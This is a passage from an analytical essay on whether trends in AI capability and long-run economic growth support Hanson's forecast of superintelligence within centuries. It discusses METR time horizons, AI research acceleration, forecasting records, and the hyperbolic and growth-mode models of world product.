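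The 50 per cent criterion is too lenient for most uses. If b in the formula is 0.7, a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a quarter as long as its horizon. A 27-hour horizon would then mean about seven hours at 80 per cent, and only 17 minutes at 99 per cent. METR has found that horizons at 50 and 80 per cent grow at similar rates, so a stricter standard may delay the date without slowing the growth. On these assumptions, a model would reach a horizon of a working year at 50 per cent first, at 80 per cent about seven months after that, and at 99 per cent about two years after the 50 per cent date. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more short tasks and a single faulty task could distort the result.

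The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks represent ordinary work. A contractor can begin one with almost no background, whereas an employee's work usually depends on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten goals. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in those fields also grew exponentially but differed greatly in length, so no single number describes what a model can do.

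The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks these differences make METR's chart misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, the tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October.

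His comparison is rougher than the ratios suggest. The higher figures were converted from a general index of ability, not measured by METR as horizons, and employees may give an AI tasks that nobody could complete as described. But OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. If the correction is a constant factor of 33, only five more doublings would make up for it, which would take about 18 months. If real-world ability is growing more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay could be much longer.

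### Famous proofs and ordinary research

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao observed that anyone could verify the counterexample very quickly, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

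Larger results followed in November, when researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI also released solutions to two problems in optimisation. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, calls them its two big open problems. One solution is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, the standard method for allocating limited resources. On these problems, AI systems have gone further than people had alone.

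That same month, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored an average of 65 per cent against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The two models are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the benchmarks did not reflect a large difference in usefulness. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

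METR's attempts to test judgement had similar results. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI for its researchers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of improvement at designing evaluations. METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline in November. There are still too few tasks of this kind for anyone to estimate a doubling time.

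An AI system can solve century-old mathematical problems and still fail at routine office research, partly because a proof needs to succeed only once. A model can produce a thousand arguments, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can discard the wrong ones and keep the one that works. Research reports have no such checker. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so if a model wrote a thousand reports, it could not pick out the best one. Training also favours tasks whose results can be checked, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success.

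These results only partly support Hanson's claim about "a wide range of mental tasks". Language models cover a wider range than any earlier machine, and gains now extend well beyond copying and arithmetic to discovering proofs. But the fastest measured growth is in tasks with checkable answers, which make up an unknown share of the work a civilisation requires.

### AI that speeds up AI research

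AI research includes both kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company warned that overall progress would probably increase more slowly than the amount of code its researchers wrote or the number of experiments they ran.

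OpenAI's follow-up in November gave more detail about the unevenness. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of the time at complex programming for the systems that run finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agent computation a day.

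The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine confidential data on its research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to three times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times faster.

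Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend. He thinks this rules out the possibility that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old pace, which one could argue from the public models alone.

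Calling progress "twice as fast" requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, just as a degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI. METR's public case rests partly on an index built from benchmark scores. If a point near the top of that index represents less real improvement than a point lower down, Anthropic's progress has sped up by less than a factor of two, and if it represents more, by more than two. The same difficulty applies to IQ points. METR also drew on interviews and internal data, so its conclusion does not depend on the index alone.

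The estimate nevertheless surprised people who had expected fast progress. Three months earlier, the most aggressive forecaster among Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4 per cent. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, thinks the report makes it much more likely that AI will soon be able to do all of the research. He thinks it makes it only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating, because experiments still need computing power and its supply might become the limit. Anthropic's data do not settle which of the three readings is right, because they show only one rise in the growth rate at one company, which could be the start of a continually accelerating trend or a one-off step.

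### How forecasts have fared

Early forecasts of when AI would reach human level were much too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists several by leading researchers. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within eight years. Hans Moravec's forecast is the closest to Hanson's reasoning. In 1988 Moravec, a roboticist, extended the exponential growth of computing power and predicted humanlike abilities by about 2010. Computers became far more powerful, but their abilities lagged behind. The site collects only failures, so it cannot show how often such forecasts are wrong.

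Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

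Todd's own forecast was also too low. In March 2025 he extended existing trends and predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

METR's data allow a simple extrapolation to be scored in the same way. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Someone who extended the seven-month doubling for 20 months would have predicted about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the 27 hours that METR reported. METR also noted at the time that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024, and that rate would have given 32 hours. The recent trend gave the more accurate forecast, even though it was based on much less data. The comparison is approximate because the tasks changed in between. The test is also short, at 18 or 20 months, and a single surprise,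 the success of reinforcement learning, could have made almost every forecast wrong at once.

Forecasters still disagree by decades about broader ability. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

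The panel answered before METR's autumn reports, and Todd's results suggest that its dates may be too late. But the panel's question requires AI to succeed in *every* occupation, so the answer depends on the tasks at which AI is weakest, and nobody has measured a trend for those. Either date would fall well within Hanson's centuries. The difference matters more for the pause in innovation that he now expects. If AI can replace human researchers by 2028, that will be almost three decades before the earliest projected peak in population, but if it takes until 2050, only six years will remain.

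## Growth rates that rise over time

Hanson's boldest extrapolation uses about two million years of data, whereas forecasts about AI use only a few years. He argues that growth will speed up, as it did when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. In his account, the growth rate stays roughly constant within each long era and jumps when the next one begins. A rival account has the rate rising continuously as the economy gets larger. Both accounts predicted much faster growth for the 2020s than the world has had.

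### Estimating two million years of world product

Official statistics cover only the last century or two. In 1998, the economic historian Brad De Long estimated world product for earlier dates from population estimates. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so multiplying population by a nearly fixed income gives a rough total. A common figure for 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, is four million people multiplied by $400 a year each.

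The early part of the series is therefore a population series in different units. Hanson accepts this because he thinks new abilities mostly led to more people, who lived no better than their ancestors, under what economists call Malthusian conditions. In the ACOUP post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux warns against extending this pattern over all of history. People began leaving Africa about 130,000 years ago and filled the last major continents only about 15,000 years ago. For much of that time, their numbers could rise because they were moving into empty land, even if their abilities stayed the same.

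The population figures are also partly guesswork. Most of those after 10,000 BC come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by the economist David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, quotes their half-joking admission that they sometimes “pulled numbers out of the sky”, though not often.

Hanson had two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. Genetic evidence suggested about 10,000 people around two million BC, and another estimate gave half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. Those two estimates cover more than 99 per cent of the period. Growth from 10,000 people to four million takes 8.6 doublings. Over 1.99 million years, that is one doubling about every 230,000 years, which is the doubling time Hanson reports for foragers. His first era of human growth therefore rests on little more than two uncertain estimates.

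### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two models to 54 estimates of world product. He revised the paper several times, and the figures changed. Those below come from the 3 May 2000 revision unless another version is named.

His first model adds several exponential curves together, as if each growth mode were a separate economy growing at its own constant rate. A small, fast-growing economy barely affects the total for a long time, but eventually makes up most of it. Four curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. One of them, which doubled every 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the industrial revolution too abrupt.

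The second model replaces the sum with a formula that economists use for things that can partly substitute for one another:

world product = (F^a + I^a)^(1/a)

Here F is the older economy, I is the new one, and a controls how sharply one gives way to the other. If a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, the total follows whichever economy is bigger, so the change is sudden. If a is close to zero, each economy boosts the other and the change is slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. He estimated it at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, where better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

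This model had only three modes and an average error of 1.7 per cent. It had as many adjustable numbers as the first model, and Hanson preferred it. For comparison, he added an earlier era in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, from 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
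| Farming | 860 years, dominant from 4700 BC | 909 years, dominant from 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years, dominant from 1730 | – |
| Industry | 15 years, dominant from 1903 | 6.3 years, dominant from 2020 |

In the preferred model, the foraging economy grew about 150 times faster than brains had, the farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the foraging one, and industry grows about 145 times faster than farming. Hanson supposed that the next step would be of similar size, in which case the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his example, the transition becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

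Other versions give different doubling times. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an announcement of the work, expected between one month and four years. An abstract of another version gives “days, not years” and adds that history suggests this only “weakly”. A later post on Overcoming Bias gives about a month.

The estimate of the next doubling time depends more on the choice of model than on the choice of version. With the plain sum, the same reasoning gives 0.05 to four years, yet the two models fit the past almost equally well.

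The date of the next transition is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper. A different way of counting doublings gave 2067 and 2075.

Hanson also tested the models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The plain sum then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. His preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase, and its estimate of when industry takes over shifted from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

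### Checking the preferred model against 2020

Events now allow a check on the growth rates as well. In the preferred model, industry doubles every 6.3 years but draws level with the older economy only in 2020. The growth of the whole economy is a weighted average of the two:

growth rate = w · (growth of I) + (1 − w) · (growth of F), where w = I^a / (F^a + I^a)

A quantity that doubles every D years grows at a rate of ln 2 / D. That is 0.693 / 6.3, or 11.0 per cent a year, for industry, and 0.693 / 909, or 0.08 per cent, for farming. In 2020 the two economies are equal, so w is one half:

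growth rate in 2020 = (11.0 + 0.08) / 2 = about 5.5 per cent a year

At that rate the world economy doubles in 12.5 years. Hanson in 2023 used a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980, which is growth of 2.9 per cent a year. World product grows more than sevenfold between 1980 and 2020 in the model, whereas a doubling time of 23.9 years implies just over a threefold increase. The plain sum is also too high, at about 4.6 per cent a year.

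Part of the gap may come from measurement. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6 per cent a year. The De Long series that Hanson used also counts some of the value of new kinds of goods, which adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to modern growth. This brings the actual rate to about 4.3 per cent. The model's figure for 2020 falls to 4.4 per cent if industry takes over in 2060 instead of 2020 and nothing else changes, so the two rates nearly agree when every allowance is made in the model's favour. But growth has fallen since the 1960s, while the model requires it to have risen.

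### Continuous acceleration

The rival account needs only one equation for the whole of history:

growth rate of y = s · y^B

Here y is world product (or population), s is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate is the same at any size, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, which is called hyperbolic growth.

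Any B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date. The equation says that y increases by s · y^(1+B) a year. Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and adding up over t years gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B · s · t

where y₀ is the starting value. The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, and y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. Since s · y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, g₀, the time remaining is

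t = 1 / (B · g₀)

If B is 0.5 and growth starts at 1 per cent a year, the trend reaches infinity in 200 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives the same figure and finds that De Long's data fit a B of between 0.5 and 0.75. Even if B is only 0.1, growth starting at 3 per cent a year reaches infinity in about 330 years.

The equation must stop working at some point before the date it gives. A forecaster needs to know how long before, but can't work that out from the equation.

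### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In the most famous forecast of this kind, published in *Science* in 1960 as *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates of world population between AD 0 and 1958, and the best-fitting exponent was close to 1.

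The date was partly a joke. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* says Heinz von Foerster supposedly chose it because it was his birthday, and his real purpose was to argue for controlling population growth. He told reporters that people's great-great-grandchildren would be “squeezed to death” rather than starve, although TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* said he did not really believe this.

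The forecast put world population at 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − year)^0.99, and for decades it looked surprisingly good. Umpleby lists a 1987 article on it entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that population was still slightly ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to its doomsday date.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
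| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

World population departed from the curve around 2000, as *End of the world in 2026?* also finds, but its growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, and has since halved. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8 per cent. Population was still above the curve then only because it had grown faster than the formula required in the 1950s and 1960s. A curve fitted to totals can therefore appear to fit for decades after the process behind it has changed, and the same could be true of a curve fitted to world product.

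### Why growth might feed on itself

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic explanation for the curve that von Foerster's team had found to fit well. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that each person is equally likely to invent something and ideas never become harder to find, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The second, from Malthus, is that population rises until incomes return to subsistence, so it grows in step with technology. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so B is 1.

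Kremer's data roughly fit this until the late twentieth century. The world's population was about 170 million in AD 1 and grew by about 0.06 per cent a year over the next two centuries. It was 900 million in 1800, growing by 0.6 per cent a year, and three billion in 1960, growing by 2 per cent. The fit is far from exact, since growth stopped between AD 200 and 400 and the population shrank during the Black Death.

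Kremer's second test compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Regions that began with more people, such as Eurasia and Africa together, later grew faster in technology and population than smaller ones such as Australia. This agrees with the model, but there are only a handful of such regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

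If ideas do become harder to find, so that β in the idea equation is above 0, B is smaller. With λ at 1 and γ as the share of output that comes from land, Kremer's model then gives

B = 1 − β · γ

With β = 3, the value in the earlier examples, B is 0.7 if land's share is one tenth, and growth still accelerates strongly. If land's share is one third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, B is 0 and growth is only exponential. Growth accelerates more when land's share is smaller because a given improvement in technology can then feed more additional people, some of whom become inventors. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with past acceleration, but only while higher output leads to more people.

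Roodman applied the equation to world product since 10,000 BC and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He estimated B at about 0.55. When he ran the model forward thousands of times from 2019, the median run reached infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side. He calculated a one in 10^69 chance that growth would never explode, but the probability is that small only because the calculation assumes the model is right.

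Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data up to a given date and comparing its predictions with the next figure. World product in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. A single smooth trend therefore does not fit the industrial revolution, when growth was faster than the model predicted, or recent decades, when it was slower.

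The check on Hanson's model can also be applied to Roodman's. If world product becomes infinite in 2047 and B is 0.55, growth in 2019 should have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year. Even on Roodman's own figures, the actual rate was little more than half that. For 2026 his smooth curve gives a world product of about $130 trillion in 1990 prices, whereas growth of 3 per cent a year since 2019 would have produced about $91 trillion.

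### The dispute over the ancient data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned whether the older numbers can support any such curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, B could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, including zero. He thought estimates based on radiocarbon dating, which infer population from the number of dated remains, were better grounded. These often show isolated bursts of growth at different times in different regions. Garfinkel was confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a trend running back to the Stone Age.

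The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the discussion that followed, but conceded that much depends on the population in AD 1. In Kremer's table, population rises from 170 million in AD 1 to 425 million in 1500. At that rate, it would grow about 450-fold in 10,000 years. In the table it grows only 43-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, so growth seems to have sped up a great deal. But the true population in AD 1 could plausibly have been 255 million, which is 50% higher. In that case, population grew 64-fold in the earlier period, while the later rate would multiply it by only about 30 in 10,000 years, so growth would have slowed down.

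Bad data weaken the case for sudden steps just as much. AI Impacts points out that world product doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. This apparent break depends on a rise in population from 7 million to 14 million, and both figures come from the part of the data that Garfinkel traced to a single paragraph.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes an archaeological test. If he is right, growth should have picked up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that support this, including signs that hunters used stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. These finds count against such a revolution, but they don't favour Hanson's model over continuous acceleration, which also predicts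 gradual change.

Garfinkel and Christiano then argued about which account to favour when the evidence is inconclusive. Christiano favours continuous acceleration because it is simpler. Hanson reported an average error of 10 per cent for a simple hyperbolic curve, against less than 2 per cent for his own models, but his models have eight adjustable numbers and should fit better for that reason alone. Christiano adds that a model of separate eras fits the period after 1500 badly, since growth was rising well before factories spread.

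Garfinkel answers that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in such different ways that it seems natural to treat them as distinct eras. Farmers, unlike foragers on the move, could accumulate cleared land and animals, and industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. He also thinks the growth after 1500 owed a lot to a one-off event, the arrival in Europe, Asia and Africa of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

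Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B is exactly 1, although any value above zero leads to the same strange result. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the last of them may already have happened. But he denied that episodes make an explosion less likely. If a growth mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks lasted for as many doublings as earlier modes did, it would end within months, and in the next mode the economy would double within hours or less.

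I find neither side's reading of the period before 1500 secure enough to build a forecast on.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

The modern data are much better, and they fit neither account well. AI Impacts finds that growth fell well behind the long-run trend during the twentieth century and that the acceleration has reversed over the past 50 years.

The slowdown has lasted fifty years, a short time in a record that covers millennia, and Christiano, in *Hyperbolic growth*, still expects acceleration to resume eventually. A reply to him measures the slowdown by how many times the economy has doubled instead of by years. In 1965 world product was growing by about 6 per cent a year. By the time of the reply it had doubled three times, but its growth rate had fallen to about 3.5 per cent. Earlier in history, apart from brief fluctuations, growth had always been faster after three doublings.

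Doublings are the fairer measure because the equation links growth to the size of the economy, not the date. With B at 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, from 6 per cent to about 19. An error that large is hard to attribute to chance. The most likely explanation is that Kremer's second assumption stopped holding because richer families began to have fewer children. More output then no longer led to the additional inventors who had made growth accelerate.

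### How much a few eras can reveal

Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on three past speed-ups. He assumes that the next one will come from the same distribution. If so, the chance that it falls between the smallest and the largest of the three is only one in two. One of the three compares two different things, the growth of animal brains and the growth of world product. Without it, only two speed-ups remain and the chance falls to one in three. The forecast's range is narrow because there are so few cases. The calculation also doesn't show whether another speed-up will happen.

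Holden Karnofsky makes a similar concession in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes). He sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. He also notes that extending either account of the past implies a dramatic acceleration this century. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both accounts rely on much the same population estimates and both overestimated recent growth.

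Today's growth rate may not be permanent. Saint-Andre (2004), in *Phase Shifts*, observes that a forager would have found a doubling time of 900 years preposterous, and a farmer would have thought the same of 15 years. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out a later rise. The growth rate has increased enormously at least once, around the industrial revolution, and probably also when farming began. Another increase is a serious possibility over several centuries, but we can't tell from the historical record when it would happen or how large it would be.

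Hanson suggests that an early sign of a new growth mode would be something small that already doubles as fast as the whole economy later will. Scientific journals may have been such a sign, since their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took about a century to double. In 2000 he pointed to computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years. New computing capacity for AI now doubles about every nine months, far faster than the economy but nearly twenty times more slowly than the mode he predicted. He also warned that processes growing this much faster than the economy almost always slow down as its total size begins to limit them.

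## Whether the trend alone leads to superintelligence

A new growth mode is not guaranteed, so it matters how much Hanson's 2012 forecast depends on one. He argued that, for many mental tasks, humanity has crossed a gap as wide as the one between mouse and human in Chalmers's comparison in the last 100,000 years, and that a few more centuries would be enough to cross another.

### Chalmers's objection

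In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Almost any steady growth will reach any level eventually, but the disputed conclusion was about what would happen "within centuries". In 300 years the Flynn effect would add about 90 IQ points, which Chalmers thought would be enough for AI+, the level just above the most intelligent human, but not for superintelligence. He allowed that economic and cultural growth might be more powerful. But Hanson himself had said that the last advance of the required size took 100,000 years, and Chalmers objected that Hanson “gives no argument for this enormous speed-up”.

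This is partly unfair, because Hanson's commentary does contain such an argument. It says that if a new growth mode outpaced industry as much as industry outpaced farming, the economy might double every few months or less, probably starting within a century or so. Econlib (2008) quotes an earlier version, in which growth becomes 60 to 250 times faster. That would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which doesn't match his own factors.)

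The growth-mode argument is weak evidence that the economy will speed up again, since it relies on two or three earlier cases, and it is no evidence that IQ gains will speed up. Hanson wrote that if growth sped up again, gains like the Flynn effect might meet the mouse standard, but nothing ties test scores to the growth rate of the economy. If gains in test scores sped up by the same factor, average scores would rise by 18 to 75 points a year, and children would outscore those born one year earlier by more than a standard deviation.

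For civilisation as a whole, Hanson hardly needed a further speed-up, because an enormous one has already happened.

### Seventeen doublings

Hanson used estimates that put world product in 10,000 BC at about $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. It is now roughly $91 trillion, so it has doubled 15.8 times. He says in his commentary that foragers doubled about once every 100,000 years, which adds another 0.9 doublings for the 88,000 years before 10,000 BC. That makes about 17 doublings in 100,000 years, most of them recent. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists nine between AD 0 and 1995, six of which ended after 1765.

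Another 17 doublings would multiply world product by about 131,000. They would take about 255 years at the 15-year doubling time Hanson gave in 2012, and about 410 years at the 24-year doubling time he used in 2023. Both figures fit "within centuries". Chalmers wanted a reason to expect 100,000 years of change in a few hundred years. Measured by world product, the reason is that the economy already grows thousands of times faster than it did among foragers.

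A constant growth rate is therefore nearly enough. To match Hanson's later figure of 300 years, the world economy would have to grow by about 4 per cent a year, compared with an average of 2.9 per cent since 1980. If it instead kept adding the same amount each year as it does now, the same increase would take about 4.5 million years.

Seventeen doublings at one rate would still be an unusually long run. Hanson found that each earlier growth mode multiplied world product by a few hundred (about eight doublings) before a faster one took over. If that pattern holds, growth will speed up well before the seventeenth doubling, but falling fertility is a reason to expect it to slow down.

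### What world product measures

The calculation assumes that world product is a fair measure of mental capacity. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* defends this assumption by arguing that clever people or machines matter because they get things done faster and more efficiently. This makes them economically productive, so any gain in intelligence large enough to matter should appear in the growth of the world economy.

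Most of the past growth, however, came from population, which rose from about four million in 10,000 BC to 8.3 billion today, or 11 doublings. Income per person rose about 27-fold, or a little under five doublings. With the foragers' earlier growth included, population accounts for about 12 of the 17 doublings. Not all of that growth came from better ideas. Population will probably peak this century, so nearly all of the next 17 doublings would have to come from income per person. At 2 per cent a year, the long-run American rate, they would take about 600 years.

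Income is a poor measure of thinking too. A family that buys a second car adds to world product without improving anyone's ability to infer or predict. World product also misses much mental progress. Copying a Bible has become five million times faster, but it now costs so little that it adds almost nothing to the total. DeLong, whose estimates Hanson used, has since made a table of long-run growth that lists the stock of ideas separately from population and income.

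The answer depends far more on the measure than on the exact growth rate.

| Measure | Doubling time | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| World's general-purpose computing capacity, 1986–2007 | 18 months | About 26 years |
| World product, Hanson's 2012 figure | 15 years | 255 years |
| World product, average since 1980 | 24 years | About 410 years |
| Income per person, long-run American rate | 35 years | About 600 years |
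| Digits a person can repeat from memory | No increase in 85 years | Never, on this trend |

Even a huge increase in any of these figures does not guarantee a gap in ability as large as the one between mice and humans. Computing capacity, for example, doubled about 14 times between 1986 and 2007, but computers still couldn't hold a conversation at the end of that period.

### One mind or many

The two gaps that Hanson compares also differ in kind. Modern people differ from their ancestors mainly in the culture they have inherited, whereas a person differs from a mouse in the mind itself. A baby born 100,000 years ago and brought up today would probably become an ordinary modern adult, since human brains had reached roughly their present size long before then, but a mouse brought up among people would not develop a human mind.

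Hanson thinks this matters little, because the benefits Chalmers described depend on what civilisation can do in total. In his reply, Chalmers wrote of “community intelligence” and disputed only how fast it would grow. Elsewhere in the reply he came close to Hanson's position. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years, and judged it at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Speed and numbers would be enough to put a being that far above people, even if it never had a thought that was beyond the physicists at Los Alamos.

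The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates these possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014). A mind can be much faster than a human mind or much better in quality, or a great many ordinary minds can together form a collective superintelligence. He observes that population growth alone has brought humanity close to collective superintelligence by Ice Age standards, which is nearly Hanson's claim.

A large group can do things that no single mind could, however brilliant. It can observe the weather in thousands of places at once, test a drug on 10,000 patients and keep up more specialities than anyone could learn in a lifetime. Its members also disagree, so others may notice what one person overlooks.

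A group of copies might lose that last advantage. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, the co-author imagines duplicating Ava, a talented AI researcher. He argues that many Avas would do better than the same number of new recruits, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic replies that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be a “groupthink factory”. Both could be right if the first few copies are worth far more than the thousandth.

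A single better mind can also consider a whole problem at once, without having to explain half-formed ideas to colleagues. For some tasks, adding more minds cannot make up for a lack of ability. For example, no number of mice could plan a hunt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this objection to a standard model of AI research. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and the paper calls this implausible.

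Hanson's trend could therefore produce a civilisation that meets Chalmers's standard on many tasks but still fails at those that need a better mind. Only machines, not any trend in unaided people, could enable it to do those tasks, and Hanson expected machines to improve faster than people.

### Hanson's reply about speed

Chalmers also thought that a leap to superintelligence would break the ordinary arrangements between old and young, because humans would have little to offer much more powerful machines, and the machines would have little reason to respect human law.

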